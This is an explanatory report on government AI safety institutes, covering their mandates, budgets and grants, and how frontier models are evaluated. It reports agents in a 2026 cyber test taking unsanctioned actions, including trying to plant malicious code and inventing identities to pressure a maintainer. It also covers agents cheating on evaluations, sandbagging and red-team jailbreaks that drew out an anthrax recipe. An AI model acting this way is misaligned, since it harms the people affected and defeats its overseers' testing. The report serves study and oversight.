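# Government AI Safety Institutes and Their Relation to Regulation, Liability and Statute

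## What a government AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for a government. Its staff work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do (such as whether it can help an amateur break into a computer network) or of how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. They also conduct and fund safety research, and brief ministers on what they find. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) counted similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain.

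Almost none of these institutes can make a company do anything. An institute's scientists may find that a model gives real help to someone building a chemical weapon, but they cannot block its release, fine its developer or order anyone to compensate a victim. Those powers, where they exist, belong to regulators, legislatures and courts.

### From a taskforce to a network

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of technical specialists that the government announced in April 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. In November the government hosted the first major international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. That month, ministers also presented to Parliament the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out their plan for a permanent body.

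The mission they gave the institute was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Developers were already testing their own models, but to no common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some tests also depend on sensitive national-security knowledge that only a government holds. The department expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

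- abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, such as hacking or work with dangerous pathogens
- harms to society, including manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- loss of control, for instance a model that deceives its operators or copies itself to other machines

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the institute was "not a regulator", that it would not declare any system safe, and that it would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

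The United States placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. Japan followed in February 2024 with an institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the Brussels think tank CFG. Some governments gave the job to a body they already had or were building for another purpose. Singapore used its Digital Trust Centre, which dates from 2022. The European Union used the AI Office, a part of the European Commission originally meant to carry out the EU's AI Act. Unlike the others, the AI Office has regulatory powers. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, these governments agreed to link their institutes in a network, and Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea joined them. Canada launched its own institute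 that November.

### The changes of name

The two best-known institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Reporters at FedScoop, a news site covering US government technology, saw the new name as a sign of a shift towards rapid development, but thought the institute's main role had stayed more or less the same.

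The US centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST was using it by 24 November 2026, when the centre asked for public comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). The name was probably changed because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

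The centre's vocabulary has changed, but this does not mean that it now works on a different class of system. In its notice of the first renaming, NIST (2025) gave the centre the task of "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The same phrase now appears on the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI". Older items on that page still use the name CAISI, as does most writing about the centre. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is also abbreviated to CAISI.

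### Where the institutes sit

The British institute began in the science department, which no longer exists as a separate ministry. On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister divided the department's functions among other departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Telecoms and online safety went to the culture department, and science went to the business department. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI across the public sector.

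The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall AI strategy, including its hopes for economic growth. This taskforce is separate from the 2023 one, though it has close ties to the institute. Jade Leung, formerly the institute's chief technology officer, is now its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. Ministers announced the arrangement in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

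The move brings the institute nearer to the Prime Minister. It also puts the people who test AI for danger in the same department as those responsible for spreading its use through the civil service. That could help if warnings reach the officials buying the systems, but it could also make unwelcome findings awkward. The arrangement is a few months old, so it is too early to tell. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office release of 12 October, reported that the institute's scientists were still doing its main job, evaluating the latest generation of models.

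The US centre has been renamed twice but has remained part of NIST, a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards and does not police companies. The EU AI Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. Canada set up its institute within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. The Canadian institute remains active, and in October 2026 the British and Canadian governments recommitted their two institutes to working together.

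### What the first institutes had in common

The standard description of these bodies comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. Its *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found three shared features. Each was a technical body inside government, had a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI rather than general responsibility for AI in its country, and had no regulatory powers.

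IAPS also sorted the institutes' work into three functions, with safety evaluations at the centre of all of them.

*Research* covers evaluations, work to make them more reliable, and basic work on making AI systems safer. For example, the UK institute publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use it.

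*Standards* are guidelines and procedures for doing something well. For example, the US centre's November draft covers tests of "uplift", the extra ability a person gains on a task by using an AI system. Anyone may comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. Companies are free to ignore such guidance, but in the EU the same kind of work contributes to binding rules.

*Cooperation* means acting as a go-between for governments, companies and researchers. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries are to share information on frontier risks and good evaluation practice, and to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

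IAPS offered its account as a simplified snapshot, and one of the three features has since become less clear. The US centre's mandate now extends well beyond safety. NIST lists assessing rival countries' systems and the state of international competition among the centre's tasks, and the centre is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The British institute's focus, by contrast, has narrowed. Its priorities in 2023 included bias and discrimination, but neither is among the research areas that the AI Security Institute now gives as examples of its work, which include cyber misuse, the control of misaligned systems and human influence.

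IAPS recorded early on that some analysts thought the institutes too specialised and feared they would neglect national competitiveness and fairness. These shifts have changed the force of that criticism, since the American body has taken up competitiveness with enthusiasm, while the worry about fairness looks stronger. Other critics complained that the institutes duplicated existing standards bodies, or that they might lose their impartiality because they were close to AI companies. The second complaint is hard to dismiss while testers depend on those companies for early access to models.

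The institutes' lack of regulatory powers has changed least. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the UK institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relied on their goodwill. The US centre works through voluntary agreements, which developers may decline or leave without legal penalty.

### Testing, regulation, statute and liability

"AI safety policy" covers at least four activities, which different people carry out under different powers, though we often speak of it as a single thing that a government has more or less of. An ordinary car shows how the activities differ.

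**Research and evaluation** is the work of finding out how a product behaves. Engineers at Euro NCAP, a European crash-test programme, crash new cars into barriers with dummies in the seats and publish a star rating. In 2017 they gave the Fiat Punto zero stars. Dealers could still legally sell it, because the ratings inform buyers but have no legal force.

**Regulation** is the making and enforcing of binding rules for companies. A regulator is a public body with legal power to do this, for example by requiring information, setting rules, stopping a release or imposing penalties. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency checks whether a new car model meets the minimum technical requirements, and a manufacturer cannot put the model on general sale without its approval. The approval does not measure how well a car protects passengers compared with its competitors, so the Punto could be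 approved and still score zero.

A **statute** is an act passed by a legislature. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, for example, makes it an offence to sell a vehicle in an unroadworthy condition. Through such acts, elected politicians decide what the public is entitled to demand of sellers and drivers, and who may enforce it. Crash tests can measure injuries, but politicians must decide how many injuries are acceptable and how much to spend on preventing them. Statutes can also create public bodies. An institute has a statutory footing when an act fixes its existence, duties or powers, so that a minister cannot undo them alone. The renamings in London and Washington, and the British institute's change of department, were all executive decisions.

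**Liability** is a legal duty to compensate others for harm. Suppose the car's brakes fail and the driver breaks her back. She can sue the manufacturer, and a judge will decide whether it owes her money and how much. The judge considers one injury that has already happened, whereas the approval authority assessed every car of that model in advance. She may win even though the model was approved and had a good star rating, because neither was a ruling on her case.

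The four do affect one another. A regulator can write a laboratory's crash test into its rules, legislators can cite the results in a debate, and a lawyer can present them in court. But in each case, someone with the authority to make a further decision has to make it.

An AI safety institute is like a crash-test laboratory, with two important differences. A laboratory can buy a car from a dealer, but an institute has to ask the developer for a model it wants to examine before release. The laboratory also works alongside an approval authority, long-standing road-traffic law and courts that have heard claims about cars for generations. Britain has no equivalent authority to license frontier models. The Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of their developers in its 2024 election manifesto, but the Labour government had not introduced the legislation by October 2026, according to *AI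 safety*, a briefing for Members of Parliament (Rough, 2026).

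## What small budgets and research grants can buy

An AI safety institute spends most of its money on staff. It also pays for computing time and may give grants to researchers outside government. The institutes' budgets differ considerably, despite their similar names.

| Body | Sum | Year or period | Rough equivalent in US dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £100 million | initial funding, 2023 | not an annual sum |
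| UK institute | £66 million | each financial year | $88 million |
| UK institute | £120 million extra | announced October 2026 | not an annual sum |
| US centre | up to $10 million | fiscal year 2026 | $10 million, or $15 million with a loan |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | five years from 2024 | $7 million |

The conversions assume about $1.33 to the pound and 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar.

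The first £100 million went to the UK institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In 2025 the UK government allocated the institute a further £240 million as part of a £2 billion package for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) gave the package's period as 2026-27 to 2029-30, so the institute's share averages £60 million a year, close to the £66 million that the AI Security Institute gives as its annual funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards. If the institute spent this evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, its budget would rise from about £60 million a year to about £100 million.

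The US centre has far less. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress allowed it "up to $10,000,000" (quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*) out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. The centre received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, counts about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years. The centre's budget for fiscal 2027 is unsettled. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

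The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. The closest official US figure is in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work in 2026. CAISI, the US centre, probably accounts for about 30 of them. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 or 29. An estimate of about 30 is also consistent with Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that the UK institute had more than three times the US centre's staff and almost six times its funding.

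### The Canadian grants

Canada's institute spends much of its budget on research outside the government department that houses it. A dedicated office in the department handles policy and international work, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. The National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses, and had 13 under way on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents. Academics propose their own projects through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity.

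CIFAR's share is C$27 million, or 54% of the C$50 million. That averages about C$6 million a year over its agreement with Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which runs from November 2024 to March 2029. The awards began well below that rate, with C$2.4 million going to 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

Ten of the 12 were "Catalyst" grants of C$100,000 each. Together they cost C$1 million, or 2% of the institute's five-year budget. That leaves about C$1.4 million for two larger "Solution Networks", in which researchers collaborate over a longer period. One network is working on AI-generated material in court cases, and the other on models that work poorly for speakers of minority dialects.

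Judging from iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, the ten small grants covered a wide range of topics. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led a project on the hidden reasons behind large language models' decisions. Other projects aimed to build a tool for detecting foreign interference, stop models memorising private information from their training data, and align AI systems with human values. Grants also supported work on AI-assisted coding and autonomous chemistry laboratories. CIFAR's wider programme also covers bias and discrimination.

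C$100,000 is about US$73,000, roughly a fifth of what IFP thinks one technical employee costs for a year. All ten grants together would employ two such people. The money goes further in a university, where the professor already has a salary and a laboratory. There it might pay a postdoctoral researcher for about a year, or a couple of graduate students and some computing time. That is enough for a paper, a dataset or a prototype, but not for a permanent team to test each new model. One project Davidson singles out is a study by Toronto's Vector Institute of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Companies will replace those models, probably within months, and somebody will then have to pay to repeat the comparison.

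British grants are somewhat larger. The UK institute's £5 million Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. At the maximum grant, the fund would support 25 projects.

### How small sums reach further

A modest public budget can matter in a field where companies spend far more, mainly because anyone can copy a good test or a new method for almost nothing.

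The clearest example is Inspect, the UK institute's free evaluation software. Testing a model takes a lot of routine code to send it the tasks, give it any tools it needs, record what it does and mark the results. If two teams write this code separately, their scores may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Inspect divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model approaches them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. A tester can switch models without changing the rest, or send the whole evaluation to a colleague in another country to repeat. British taxpayers paid to develop Inspect, and an institute with a tenth of the budget can use it the same day, though someone still has to devise good tasks and interpret the scores.

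#### The Alignment Project

Governments can also pool small sums with other funders. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced a C$1 million contribution to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK institute leads. The project supports research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It began with £15.9 million (C$29 million) from a coalition that included the charity Schmidt Sciences, the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Researchers can apply for grants of up to C$1.8 million and for dedicated computing time, and private investors offer venture capital for commercial ideas.

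The computing time may be worth as much to an academic as the grant, since few universities can afford large experiments on AI models. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told Greenberg of the technology site DIGIT that alignment research was moving too slowly to keep up with AI development. Irving hoped that money, computing and people from other disciplines would bring more ideas to the field.

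Canada's contribution equals about 3% of the coalition's money. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four Canadian projects that followed. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus specialised computing and expert support.

- Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable guarantees about how several AI agents will behave together.
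- Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is asking whether corrective training after a model's release can be trusted as a safety measure, or whether developers need something more fundamental.
- Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, is generating artificial data from particle physics. Because the researchers know exactly what patterns the data contain, they can check whether a model has learned them.
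- Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, is working on ways to estimate very rare failures.

Jiang's problem shows how valuable inexpensive mathematical research could be. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. A tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing even one, and will probably conclude that the model is safe. But a service that answers 100 million questions a day would give about 100 dangerous answers in that time. Statisticians already have methods for estimating the probability of rare events. One is to test more often under conditions where failures are more likely, then correct the estimate for that bias. Brooks notes that evaluators of language models seldom use such methods. If Jiang can adapt them, every institute and company could use the result without paying for the research again.

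Four one-year projects may well produce nothing that a developer adopts, and with so few, expecting much from any one of them would be unwise.

#### Specialists inside government

The UK institute's largest investment is its staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a report from the New York Times, described a visit to its "red team", which simulates attacks on AI systems. Four members were trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. It refused at first, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

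The institute shares such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. A few public employees can thus improve a product that hundreds of millions of people use, while the company pays for the repair. By May 2026 the institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

Specialists are also useful to the government that employs them. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, the UK institute published its findings within six days, so ministers did not have to rely on the developer's account. The institute also works with Britain's national security agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. A university department with the same budget would find it hard to offer both rapid findings and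 these security ties.

#### Joint testing

The international network of institutes lets its members divide up work that none of them could easily do alone. Canada and Australia, for example, lead its research on AI-generated content. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and NIST used that name when it announced a list of the network's key practices.

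Singapore and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise to test whether models' safeguards still work outside English. The members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Some prompts were requests for help with violent or non-violent crimes, or attempts to extract private information or material protected by intellectual property law. Others were "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Both an AI model and human reviewers marked the answers.

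The members found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the automated marking also varied, which is a problem for institutes with little money because automated marking is one of the main ways to keep testing cheap. An English-speaking team would have missed both problems, and hiring speakers of ten languages would have cost any single institute much more than sharing the work. The models were open-weight, so the members did not have to negotiate access with a company. A joint test of an unreleased model would be harder to arrange.

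### What the money does not cover

Computing is expensive, and the amount available affects the findings, since a model often scores higher when testers let it use more computing per task. The think tank IFP's estimates for the US centre set computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, which is less than $6 million a year even in its most generous budget, $84 million in total. The UK institute avoids some of the problem because it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it does not have to buy out of its £66 million.

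AI companies can also supplement small public budgets. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new British laboratory for AI and biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the UK institute, but the credits are worth up to three times the institute's annual budget. Such gifts let public bodies do much more, but also make them somewhat dependent on firms whose products they may want to criticise.

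Governments cannot match the companies' salaries either. The UK institute pays staff below its senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, according to The Star, and many of them turned down packages worth millions. For the US centre, IFP assumes a typical salary of $195,200, at the top of the standard federal pay scale. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to come for "tours of duty", a phrase some of the British staff also use. People do accept these jobs for reasons other than pay, but an institute that relies on short stints must keep recruiting and accept that some of its former testers will go to work for the companies they tested.

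An institute also cannot test everything. Shared software makes each evaluation cheaper to run, but the work still requires a lot of skilled labour. Testers have to try different tools and instructions with a model to find the combination that produces its best performance. IFP points out that they may then need to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. They have to start again with the next release. NIST lists 2026 evaluations by the US centre of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August.

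Some limits on what institutes can do have nothing to do with their budgets. The UK institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their best models. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access to Mythos for safety testing, so doubling the budget of Canada's institute that spring would not have let it test the model.

### Whether larger budgets would help

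IFP has made the most detailed case for spending more. It took the jobs that the Trump administration had given the US centre in 2025 and estimated the staff, computing and contracts that each would need. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but would have to neglect many of its other duties. An "equipped" centre, able to do everything on the list, would cost $84 million:

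| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about $32 million |

At $350,000 per person, the proposal would fund about 150 people for the four main kinds of work, making the American institute somewhat larger than the British one. IFP compares the cost to the price of a single F-35 fighter jet. It argues that the government was badly prepared for Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, despite more than a year of warnings about AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. Weeks after the release of Mythos, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

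IFP's estimate of $84 million may be too low if testers need to rebuild evaluations often. IFP expects that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", which is hard to believe when new models keep mastering tests designed to be difficult. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to this work as Britain does, but that figure is probably too high. Britain's £66 million is about 0.005% of its public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion. The same share of a $7 trillion federal budget is about $350 million, which is still more than 20 times what the US centre has.

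A larger budget has wide support. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, including software companies and universities as well as safety groups, asked Congress to give NIST and the centre more money (ARI, 2026). At the July hearing Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has sponsored a bill on the centre, thought it would eventually need close to $100 million a year. The administration's request is much smaller. It would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, close to IFP's "limited" version, but cut NIST's work on biotechnology by $20.4 million and on cybersecurity and privacy by $4.5 million. The centre tests for biological and cyber risks, so it might well want help from NIST colleagues in those fields.

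Transformer, a publication about AI policy, doubts that money is the main constraint. It reported that the US centre had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but little say in important decisions. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which the centre is part of, blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the technology a few days earlier, but the outcome apparently depended much more on a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. In April the White House had removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job.

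Transformer contrasts this with Britain, where the institute seems to have more influence with the rest of government. The safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic have published for recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This comparison cannot show whether money or influence explains the difference, because the UK institute has more of both. Its budget may even account for some of its influence, since officials and companies have more reason to listen to a team that regularly finds things they have missed.

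Better evidence is Transformer's report that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026. Senator Budd's office (2026) sent a letter about similar reports to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on 26 June. The order cannot have applied to everything for long, because NIST has since posted an item about GLM-5.3, the Chinese model released in August. But the order cost nothing to impose, and a centre with $84 million would have had to obey it too. Extra money would have paid for more tests, but the public might never have seen the results.

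## What an evaluation shows and what it leaves undecided

An institute with enough money and permission to publish still has to turn a general worry about a new model into a usable result. Testers choose a harm, describe how a model could contribute to it, build tasks, get the model to perform as well as it can, compare its score with that of human experts, and report the findings. Different people see the results of each step.

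### From a worry to a score

One worry is that criminals will use a model to break into a company's computer network. The UK institute's published research agenda shows that it studies harms of this kind. Its staff work out how a model could help an intruder, who has to find a weak point, get in, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach the valuable data. A model might be very good at some of these steps and useless at others. Experts from the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science agencies work closely with the institute, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Outsiders see little of the detail, which would also be useful to an intruder.

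Next, testers build tasks that stand in for the steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes several kinds. The easiest to run are sets of questions or short puzzles that a computer can mark. Longer tasks require the model to write a complete document, such as a laboratory protocol. For the break-in, testers can use a cyber range, a simulated network containing hidden short pieces of text called flags. They give the task to an agent, a model with tools that let it carry out many steps on its own. The agent shows that it has completed a stage by finding the flag there.

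The institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but outsiders cannot judge whether the tasks were good.

Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation, because a determined criminal would not give up after one badly worded request. They improve the instructions, add tools, allow repeated attempts and, where the developer agrees, switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This can change the result considerably. After two weeks' work on the tools and instructions around one leading model, AISI researchers raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The transcripts, which record everything the model did, mostly stay with the testers.

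A raw score means little without a comparison. The institute gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. For cyber tasks, experts estimate how long a person would need. A "20-hour task" is one that experts think would take 20 hours, and nobody may have timed it. Testers also grade the tasks by difficulty, from "apprentice" (one to three years of professional experience) to "expert" (at least ten). Language models mark many of the open-ended answers, so somebody has to check their marking.

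Several audiences then receive different versions of the findings. The developer learns about weaknesses, sometimes before release. National security officials and foreign counterparts also receive findings, which might one day be used as evidence in court. The public usually receives the least information. The institute sometimes publishes results for a named model, as it did for Mythos, but the Trends Report combines results and omits the names of models and companies. It shows that some recent systems have much weaker safeguards than others, but not which ones.

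### The UK institute's results

The Trends Report was the institute's first public summary of its testing. It covers two years of work on more than 30 models and focuses on those released between 2022 and October 2025. Testers normally ran each task ten times on each model. The table compares the best models from different dates, and even the later figures are more than a year old.

| Test | Earlier models | Models in 2025 |
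|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified tasks in copying itself to other computers | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |

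The 60% improvement in the biology row is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the model answered about 61% of the questions correctly. The models also completed their first expert-level cyber task in 2025, but they still struggled with a realistic attack that required success at each successive stage.

A model that answers questions well may not help a person do harm, so the institute also ran studies with human volunteers. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a laboratory protocol for work with viruses had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group who had only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that there is one. This is better evidence about misuse than a test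 score, though someone with a feasible protocol still has to do all the laboratory work.

To test safeguards, the institute's experts looked for "universal jailbreaks", single attacks that work for many kinds of forbidden request. They found one for every system they tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government press release that accompanied the report, describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

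The improvement is real, but it was measured between two models and only on biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. The testers saw much less progress on other subjects and on open-weight models. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the company had put into them. The testers measured whether a model complied with forbidden requests, so the results do not show that a novice could have used the answers.

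Several of the report's findings were soon out of date. In December 2025 the institute's researchers estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months. In 2026 they put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. By that spring, two models had completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in full, according to AISI's list of its publications. Leading open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks through most of 2025, but by July 2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months. In February the institute's red team developed an automated way to find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so hours of expert effort may now be a poor guide to how hard an attack would be.

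The largest change was in what models do unprompted. At the time of the Trends Report, no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously. In late July 2026 two did so during a routine cyber test, as AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed. The institute had run seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all, with access to the live internet. In ten of the runs, it counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a successor to the Mythos model of April, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone; it was trying to complete its task. The maintainer refused, and the institute has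 found no resulting harm.

### Why a score is a lower bound

If an agent finds the flag by the intended route, it can do the task. A failure tells the testers much less, because the task may have been beyond the agent, or they may have given it the wrong tools, poor instructions or too little computing power. A score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do.

The amount of computing a model uses during a test has become a large part of the problem. Testers measure it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they usually stop a run when it reaches a set number. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this limit used to matter little, because older models soon got stuck however many tokens they had left. Newer models can keep working, checking and correcting themselves. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing, shows how much a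 low limit can understate what a model can do.

Testers measured how long a cyber task could be, in human working time, before a model's chance of completing it fell below 80%. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models reached about 2 hours. When the testers paid for up to 50 million tokens per task and changed nothing else, the same models reached about 14 hours.

Longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying. One of the institute's ranges simulates an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

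Low-budget tests also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra computing. For models released over the past year, the researchers found a trend about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A government relying on low-budget tests could underestimate both what models can do now and how soon they will do more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) pointed out that the most informative tests may be expensive, which is awkward for public bodies. An institute with little money will tend to understate models' capabilities, and its reports may be more reassuring as a result.

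Testers can partly guard against this by raising the computing limit in stages and plotting the scores. If the curve is still rising when they stop, they know the model could do better. If it has flattened, more computing of the same kind probably won't help, although better tools still might. On a set of health questions, every model's scores levelled off within its usual limit. Extra computing seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works.

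A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when instructed to. For its Trends Report, the institute used software to search more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of sandbagging. It found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, though a few models noticed the test and behaved differently. The search would have missed a model that concealed its reasoning.

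Evaluations can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 the institute found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the flag through a mistake in the test has still done something clever, but testers may wrongly credit it with the skill they meant to measure. A success therefore counts toward the lower bound on a model's ability only if testers have read the transcript and found no cheating.

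To show that a model *cannot* do something, testers have to add judgement to their results. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR's staff concluded that the tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. They still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. They based this on earlier trends, the mistakes they had seen the model make and a little extra information from Anthropic, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than a measurement.

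### What a clean record leaves open

Testers of safeguards and behaviour often hope to find no failures. If a model behaves properly on all 300 test requests, how often might it still fail in use?

Let *p* be the probability of failure on a single request. If the trials are independent, the probability of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)^300. The testers want the largest value of *p* that would still give them a 5% chance of such a clean record:

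(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/300, or 1%.

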